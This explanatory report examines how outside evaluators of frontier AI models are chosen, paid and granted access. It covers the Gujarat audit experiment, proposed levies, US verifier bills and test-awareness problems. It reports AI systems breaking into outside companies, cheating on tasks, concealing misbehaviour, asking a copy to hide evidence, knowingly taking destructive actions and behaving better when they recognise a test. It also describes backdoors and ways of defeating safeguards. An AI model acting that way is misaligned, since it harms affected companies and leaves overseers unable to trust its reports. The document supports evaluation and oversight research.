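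A rival company easily meets most of the conditions. It has its own experts, computers and money, it can test public models for as long as it likes, and the developer can't tell it what to conclude. But it gains when the developer's model looks bad, so it can be independent of the developer without being impartial. The conditions are meant to stop others from influencing the evaluator, and they don't exclude an evaluator with its own motive. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) exclude anyone who holds equity in the company under evaluation, but a competitor doesn't need shares to have an interest in the result. When two rivals agree to test each other, each may also soften its findings in the hope of similar treatment.

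A government body that tests models while its government promotes the national AI industry usually has the staff, computers and stable budget to repeat and continue its tests, but it is less independent of those who supply these resources. The British government has a £500 million venture fund for domestic AI start-ups, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) will help it evaluate companies, according to Hashim in *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. Advising the fund is not in itself a conflict of interest, but one would arise if AISI later tested a model from a company the fund had backed, because a bad result would reduce the value of the government's investment. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* credits outside evaluations with legitimacy because they are often free of conflicts of interest. That is easier to accept when the British state has no stake in the developer.

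Friendships between evaluators and developers are harder to assess, because an evaluator with such ties may still meet every formal condition for independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest. Such ties might unduly influence an evaluator, who may go easy on a friend without noticing, and outsiders can't observe whether this has happened.

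Apollo's published rules exclude staff with a financial interest from an evaluation, but do not cover friendships. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. That would weaken some ties, but not those that come from working in the same small profession. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. These are reasons to doubt that METR could restrain Anthropic, but a small organisation without legal powers can still report honestly.

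### Whether full independence is possible

None of these evaluators is fully independent, and perhaps none could be. Developers own the unreleased models, someone has to pay for the work, and most people who understand the technology well have colleagues or friends in the industry. If full independence is impossible, a definition that requires it would disqualify every evaluator and give readers no way to choose between them.

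Independence is usually described as a matter of degree. Adan and colleagues use a scale from none to high, on which the levels differ in practical ways, such as whether an evaluator can publish without permission or rerun a test after a company objects. A contract can also improve an evaluator's position. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and evaluator agree on access before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict it when the evaluator finds something worrying. It also warns that a developer's control over an evaluator's notes and records can undermine the evaluator's independence.

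Evaluators can also disclose the limits on their independence, which helps readers decide how much weight to give their findings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. They call the review "relatively lightweight" because it relied solely on the company's internal report.

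Disclosure is less useful when the developer can veto publication. If Anthropic had used its veto, readers would have seen neither the review nor the statement about the veto. Published reviews therefore can't show how often developers block other reviews. Evaluators may also write more cautiously when they know a company can stop publication, even if it never does. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to reveal whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

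## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer with no say over an evaluator's conclusions may still choose which evaluator to hire and whether to hire it again. This gives an evaluator that wants more work a reason to be lenient, even if the developer never asks for a particular result. The best evidence that this incentive changes findings comes from outside AI, above all from an experiment on factories in India.

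### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly outside audit. Each factory in the experiment chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not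 taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system, and the rest, chosen at random, moved to a new one with four changes:

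1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not which readings the colleges would check.
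4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

Each auditor's score was the mean of two averages, one for water readings and one for air. An auditor whose readings all matched the repeat checks scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

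Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. In that group, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. Roughly six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reformed group. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

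Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement held when the researchers compared each of these firms' work under the two systems, so the reform did not succeed merely by replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from paying its auditor on the side. If repeat checks were the only change, auditors known for leniency would still get more work. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether factories would have accepted a levy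 to fund it.

### Drug trials and credit ratings

An auditor in Gujarat could invent a number. AI evaluators make many more judgements, and their results could favour a client without any falsification, which makes medicine a useful comparison. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers on the subject for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored ones did.

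Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But a well-run trial can still make a drug look better than it is if it compares the drug with a weak alternative, and a manufacturer may leave disappointing trials unpublished.

This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat study, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Manufacturers may pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising. They also often design the trials they sponsor and hold the data, so the review may be better evidence about in-house testing than about outside evaluators hired by a developer.

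Credit rating is closer to paid AI evaluation, since agencies sell a judgement to the companies they judge. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get the top rating for a package of securities could take it to another agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. That pattern is hard to explain by a general difference in the agencies' methods.

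### What carries over to AI testing

Developers choose their evaluators and can replace them, much as Gujarat's factories could with their auditors. Price competition could also do similar damage in AI, because an evaluator that bids low has to spend less on eliciting the model's capabilities, which can make a dangerous model look safe.

The repeat checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. A second team can measure the pollutants in a factory's waste water in the same way as the first, but two honest AI evaluators can get different results because they used different set-ups. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team could penalise the one that worked harder to bring out a model's abilities. Repeat checks would suit narrower findings better. For example, a second team could rerun a benchmark on a saved copy of the same model, or try a reported method of getting past its safeguards.

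Random assignment also needs enough evaluators who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 certified audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and they all measured the same pollutants. AI evaluators are few and concentrate on different risks, so a lottery might assign a biology test to experts on deception.

Reputation probably also affects nonprofit evaluators differently from commercial auditors. A Gujarati audit firm known for leniency could win customers. METR and similar nonprofits publish many findings under their own names and depend on donors who presumably want candour, so they could lose support by being lenient. This gives some reason to expect less distortion among nonprofit evaluators than among firms that depend on developers' fees.

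Factories cut their pollution because a regulator that could fine or close them would see the truthful reports. Changing who pays an AI evaluator could make its findings more accurate without making the developer act on them. The direction of the Gujarat result probably applies to AI, but the 80% reduction does not.

### How developers choose and pay evaluators now

Some evaluators work by invitation and take no fee, as METR does when it reviews developers' risk reports. The developer still chooses whom to invite. An evaluator that is not invited back loses access instead of income, which may be just as serious for an organisation that exists to study unreleased models. The arrangement also depends on donors willing to fund work whose main beneficiaries include some very rich companies.

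Other evaluators, such as Apollo Research and Irregular, work under paid contracts. How much a contract compromises an evaluator depends partly on how much of its income comes from one client. A firm with many clients can afford to lose one, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that specialises in those models has few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also say the field should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

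Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, is the biggest contract of this kind so far. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that Accenture evaluators would work inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models stay within their intended limits. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

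Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, but it accepts the main objection to this arrangement. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said when it announced the arrangement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither yet existed.

The two companies also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt a product that Accenture uses heavily and helps its clients adopt.

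In October Anthropic set out what it looks for in an evaluator, including that it not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture has yearly revenue of around $70 billion, so it is unlikely to depend on Anthropic's fees and could survive a dispute with a developer more easily than a small nonprofit could. But a company can have a strong interest in a favorable result without depending on it. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, which rule out other significant business with the developer, would appear to disqualify Accenture.

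Consulting firms may still be useful as evaluators. Accenture sees how ordinary companies use AI, which few specialist evaluators do, and it can hire more people than donors are likely to fund. It would be safer for Accenture to evaluate developers whose products it does not help sell, but it might find few of them because it works with most of the industry.

Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues regard this voluntary approach as continued self-regulation, because each company still chooses and pays its own evaluator.

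### Levies, pooled funds and assignment

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for evaluations but a third body select the evaluator. They call the evaluators "independent verification organisations", a term that US legislators also use for licensed evaluators of AI systems.

The plan has two main institutions. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as verifiers and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator, housed in that body but governed separately, would collect money from developers, assign a verifier to each job and pay that verifier. Neither developers nor verifiers would help run the fund.

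Several existing schemes contain parts of this plan.

| Scheme | How it works | Weakness as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (US) | The law makes public companies and brokers pay for a body that oversees auditors | Companies still choose and pay their own auditors |
| Drug review fees (US, since 1992) | Drug companies pay for the government's review of their trial results | The companies still run the trials |
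| "Skilled person" reviews (UK) | The financial regulator can order a review at a firm's expense | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, which reviews decisions on users' posts | The trust relies on Meta for further money |
| International Accord | Clothing brands pay sliding-scale fees into a joint programme on factory safety | Brands join voluntarily |
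| Health Effects Institute (US) | The government and vehicle makers jointly fund research on air pollution, and separate committees review it | It needs public money, and funders must stay out of the reviews |

None of these schemes combines compulsory fees, a common fund and assignment by a third body. The Gujarat experiment combined a common fund with assignment by a third body, but only for two years. When Duflo and colleagues published the experiment's results in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of its reform.

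A levy has the clearest precedent. Kalkar and colleagues justify it because developers profit from the risks they create and know more about them than anyone else. Fees would rise with the number of models, the size of changes to them and the difficulty of the assessment. Developers would pay in advance, so they could not withhold money after a bad result. A levy requires legislation and a power to pursue companies that don't pay. It also gives the industry a reason to lobby for low fees. If fees are too low, an audit can cost more than the auditor receives, as happened under the old system in Gujarat.

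Pooling the money means that payments are not tied to individual reports. The proposed fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This reserve is the plan's closest equivalent to the repeat checks in Gujarat. But a few very large developers would supply most of the money at first, so the fund would still depend on the industry being evaluated. The fund would also have to pay for staff, security, appeals and yearly audits of its accounts.

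Having a third body assign evaluators does the most to prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one. Under the plan, verifiers would bid for each job with a detailed testing plan, and a committee would compare prices only among bids that met its technical and security requirements. A developer could object to a verifier that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Verifiers would be paid after completing each stage of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

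A committee can match expertise to the job better than a lottery can, but its discretion gives developers and verifiers a reason to lobby it. The process could also be slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months, and inviting bids, settling objections and arranging access could use up much of that time. Appointing verifiers for a year or more would avoid repeating these steps for each release, but it would also give verifier and developer longer to grow close.

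The four people who wrote the proposal have an interest in the field it would finance. All belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also belong to Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems. They acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist or have no mandate for this work.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a less drastic reform, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be easier to set up because developers could keep hiring their own evaluators. It would be better at catching careless or dishonest work than at catching an auditor's habit of giving a good client the benefit of the doubt.

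### US laws and bills on licensed verifiers

American legislators have mostly focused on who qualifies as an evaluator. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of laws and bills, which describes their status in October 2026.

| Measure | Who designates evaluators | What is mandatory | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | The state's Government Operations Agency | Organisations that want to act as verifiers need a designation; developers need not use them | Designation by 2028 |
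| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted May 2026) | The Department of Consumer Protection, which may approve up to five verifiers | Nothing for developers, who can take part in a pilot scheme | No start date listed |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | No designating body specified | Yearly outside audits of catastrophic risks at large developers of frontier models, the most capable kind | 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced in Congress July 2026) | The US Department of Commerce, through licences | Outside assessments of catastrophic risks every six months at very large frontier developers | Only if it becomes law |

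California and Connecticut create official evaluators, but no one has to use them. Illinois requires large developers to hire auditors but does not create an official list. The FRONTIER AI Act would create official evaluators and require large developers to hire auditors. California also passed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and requires them to join by 2029.

The survey does not record who pays under any of the four measures. Illinois requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. A strict reading of "financially independent" would exclude any auditor paid by a developer, so the audits would need another source of money before the first ones in 2028. A looser reading, closer to accounting practice, would allow the fee but forbid other ties, such as shares.

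In Connecticut, a company whose AI system passes voluntary verification can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This could draw in firms that would otherwise avoid scrutiny, but it also makes a favourable report more valuable, which gives companies a reason to look for the most lenient verifier if they can choose among the approved ones.

Federal legislators have a second proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under it, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers to audit frontier models twice a year. The draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection would make it easier for a verifier to publish unfavourable findings about a rich company, but it would also remove a penalty for careless work. The draft would override some state laws on AI, which might include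 parts of those just enacted.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for the FRONTIER AI Act in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verifiers. They cite several incidents that became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, unnoticed at the time. The public learned of these failures because the companies reported them. Regular outside assessments would make such incidents harder to hide, though an assessor might not have found what the developer had missed.

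Freedman and Hadfield also expect the law to create a market for verification, which would attract engineers and auditors and eventually help insurers price AI risks. In Gujarat's market for audits, auditors were certified and nominally faced severe penalties, but factories chose them and the regulator rarely followed up on their reports. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none of the four American measures has a third body assign evaluators to developers. Licensing can keep out unqualified firms, but a developer free to choose among licensed firms can still pick the one that gives it the least trouble.

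## What evaluators are allowed to see

An evaluator under no pressure can still miss a dangerous fault if the developer gives it too little access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what an evaluator can do with a model, what it learns about how the developer built and tested the model, and how much time it has. A developer can restrict some of these more than others.

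### From the public product to the developer's files

Anyone can test a public product and find out how it behaves for ordinary users. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists several tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran in 2025 without the companies' involvement. Such tests can begin only after release, when any harm may already have started. The product's filters can hide what the model can do, and request limits can leave an evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics. Researchers who probe a product without permission may also face legal risks.

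Some evaluators get black-box access before release, with higher limits on use. More attempts make rare behaviour visible. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the number of tasks an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

In OpenAI's replay of its employees' work, GPT-6 Astra seriously overstepped about once in 1,600 tasks, so an outsider would need to run roughly 4,800 similar tasks to be fairly sure of seeing it happen. Higher usage limits allow evaluators to run more tasks and also let the model work longer on each one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in AISI's simulated network attacks. Performance was still improving at the largest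 budget, so that result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

A version without safeguards shows whether a model could have fulfilled a request it refuses. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra's score was almost 27 points higher when refusals counted as correct. A version that never refuses would show how many of the refused questions Astra could answer correctly. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version. Some evaluators can also switch a product's outer filters on and off, which lets them distinguish requests the model itself refuses from those a filter blocks.

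A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can show how it arrived at an answer. This helps an evaluator tell a model that can't do a task from one that is failing on purpose, and a real solution from cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

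The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's internal activity before it produces any words. Anthropic examined its own Claude Mythos 5 this way, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its June 2026 system card reported that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. An evaluator who saw only the outputs might have thought the model was acting by mistake.

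A range of partial, "grey-box" arrangements falls between black-box and white-box access. One gives the evaluator log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. If a dangerous answer is a single token with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing it, but could read its probability from a single attempt using log-probabilities. They save fewer attempts when the answer is long, because the model can word it in many ways.

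Evaluators can learn things from training records, internal documents and conversations with staff that they could not learn from the model alone. For example, OpenAI told METR about incidents during its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator running its own tasks might never have seen this. For METR's risk assessment of early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI.

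An evaluator can have one of these levels of access without the levels below it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed in advance and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. The investigators therefore could not test for themselves whether the model would do the same thing again.

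### The argument against relying on outputs

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of closed models had little more than black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that rigorous audits need more.

One argument against relying on black-box evaluation is that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A black-box evaluator has to guess which inputs matter, and some faults are almost impossible to find by guessing. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, which could be any phrase.

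White-box access reduces guesswork because an evaluator can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, then use the results to move step by step towards an input that defeats the safeguards. Attackers can partly imitate this on closed models by developing attacks on open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. An evaluator without white-box access can do the same, but will miss weaknesses that the open models don't share.

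Casper and colleagues also claim that white-box methods can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier can detect from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than many even-handed answers, but only if the classifier is good enough to find the information when it is there. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that white-box methods are imperfect.

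An evaluator that can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on new examples, can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a language model's safety training. This matters for any model that customers can fine-tune or thieves might steal.

Finally, the paper argues for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documents and the results of in-house tests. Two studies of widely used public datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. Nobody could have traced it by prompting the models. Evaluators who know what the developer has already tested can also avoid repeating that work.

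Casper and colleagues conclude that evaluators should state what access they had and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access, but they do not demand white-box access for every audit. Three of the paper's contributors worked at Apollo Research, which stands to gain from deeper access. Other researchers can check the technical claims on open-weight models, so this interest matters more for the paper's judgement that the risks to developers are manageable.

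*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that evaluators should have at least black-box access. The same black-box method works on any model regardless of its internal design, carries fewer risks for the developer and measures how the system behaves. The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, since this one sets a minimum and the other explains what an evaluator cannot do with only that much access.

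### How much difference deeper access makes

Goyal and colleagues ran an experiment to measure the value of access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor on three tasks, and varied how much of a model each probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. In tests on 1,650 small models, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the models' internal workings reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which an auditor can estimate from the outputs alone.

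The second task was to catch a developer that secretly answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probes by how often they rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing would score 0.50. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50 however many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The layers nearest the output added 0.06, and those nearest the input added 0.05. A developer can easily swap one answer, but if evaluators can see the layers, it would also have to fake all the internal activity that led to the answer.

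For the third task, the probes had to detect lies by four open-weight language models. They scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations but without access to the models' hidden layers, where the internal processing happens. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to more layers barely improved the scores.

These scores came from models instructed to lie. When the researchers tried the same probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something dangerous, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, more access made the probes slightly worse, probably because they had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. White-box access therefore gives an evaluator more information, but not necessarily a reliable way to interpret it.

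The first two tasks used tiny models, and better probes might have done more with the same access, so the exact figures won't carry over to commercial systems. Goyal and colleagues also cite an "auditing game" in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and its training data found the objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. Because the successful team had both, the result doesn't show which it needed.

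Goyal and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to reveal a model's internals could offer more queries or computing power instead. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another, and point out that backdoors are very hard to find from outputs even with the full training data. In the experiments, extra queries or computing power made up for the lack of internal access well when measuring unequal treatment, partly when detecting lies, and hardly at all when catching swapped answers. A developer and an evaluator therefore need to agree on what the evaluation is meant to find out before they negotiate access.

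The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, requires "appropriate" access for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access to define that term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and the chain of thought | Topics in the training data, existing safeguards, brief statements about in-house tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
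| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds detailed descriptions of in-house test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater abilities |
| AL3 | Adds full white-box access | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full in-house reports | More than 20 business days | Launches that depend on the evaluation |

They think the leading developers could reach AL2 now. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

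### Theft, misuse and trade secrets

Developers object to deeper access mainly because it could lead to leaks. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a competitor would gain the product of a very expensive training run. Partial access carries risks too, since researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of closed models' design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and an evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

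The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and weights. But evaluators often can't know what information is necessary until they have looked. Google went further in 2021, telling EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

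As a technical safeguard, Casper and colleagues propose letting evaluators run white-box analyses on the developer's own servers, which return the results but never release the weights. In one version, the evaluator builds its tests on a mock model that it can inspect freely, and the developer then runs them on the real one. Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult. A small subset of the weights may reveal little, but some combinations of weights and internal activity could let an outsider reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else decides whether to uphold the objection.

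Evaluators who need unrestricted access could work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Embedded evaluators already work inside some developers. The legal safeguards, mostly borrowed from financial auditing, are confidentiality clauses, written terms for each engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. But they concede that, without outside legal backing, developers may find it harder to hold auditors to such rules.

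Evaluators also need to keep some information secret, especially private benchmarks that a developer could train on. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a cryptographic method that keeps the benchmark secret without moving the model's weights to the evaluator's computers. Benchmark developers have used it to test a proprietary frontier model. The next step is to extend it to the largest models, which run across many machines. The method solves a narrower problem than the one Casper and colleagues raise, because an evaluator who runs a secret benchmark still judges the model only by its outputs.

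*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports solid academic agreement that deeper access permits more scrutiny and that secure facilities can make such access possible. It also notes that existing facilities fall short of what is possible. Cost may be part of the reason, since the developer's staff have to build the safeguards and supervise visitors. The most ambitious plans also face technical obstacles. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now.

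### Models that recognise a test

Testers usually assume that a model will behave in ordinary use as it did in the test, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide an ability that would delay its release. Anthropic's June system card describes rates of test awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and adds that the model did not always put this awareness into words.

A simple calculation shows how far this can distort a result. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and never misbehaves in those, but behaves normally in the rest. If the evaluator observes a failure rate f, then

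real failure rate = f / (1 − a)

In the worst case, a model never fails a test it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, its real failure rate is twice the observed one. If it recognises all of them, the evaluator sees no failures, whatever the real rate is. Real models are unlikely to follow this worst case exactly, but an evaluator who sees only outputs has no good way to estimate what share of the tests the model recognises.

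Access to a model's chain of thought can help evaluators interpret its answers. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly in at least 99.6% of cases on each test. According to OpenAI's account, Apollo found that the reasoning in 52% of these samples showed clear signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control version without the threat. GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it was honest or because it recognized what the testers wanted. METR and Apollo have been able to read this kind of reasoning in OpenAI's models since GPT-5.

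Evaluators who read a model's chain of thought see only what the model writes there. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card includes a measure of "metagaming", which is reasoning by the model about how it will be graded or monitored. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to stress that it measures metagaming only when the model puts it into words, and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. Because Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did, a transcript that shows no problems is weaker evidence when it comes from Astra.

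White-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity, can help detect when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searched for internal signs of this awareness and then studied the effects of suppressing them. If a model behaves worse when these signs are suppressed, its good behaviour in the test depended partly on its awareness of being tested. An outside evaluator without white-box access can't run this check and has to rely on the developer's report.

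GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and sometimes concealed misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had noticed these problems and would probably notice worse ones. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning alone, an evaluator could find grounds for concern in any result. To tell whether a model is well behaved or hiding its misbehaviour, METR needs other evidence, such as whether training rewarded concealment. It says that pre-release tests cannot supply this without deep access to the developer's internal systems, and it now proposes to examine developers' training and internal incidents directly.

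### Time as a form of access

In April 2025, METR complained that it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had also used only simple scaffolds. It expected more work on elicitation to raise the scores, so the published scores were only a minimum.

Evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, build suitable scaffolds or rerun failed tests, according to Charnock and colleagues. They rely on existing methods and tend to find only the obvious problems. Longer access periods can delay a release and take up the developer's staff time, and the model may change before the evaluation ends.

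Conditions improved for METR soon after its complaint. In August 2025 METR reported that it had received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. The EU's Code of Practice similarly treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

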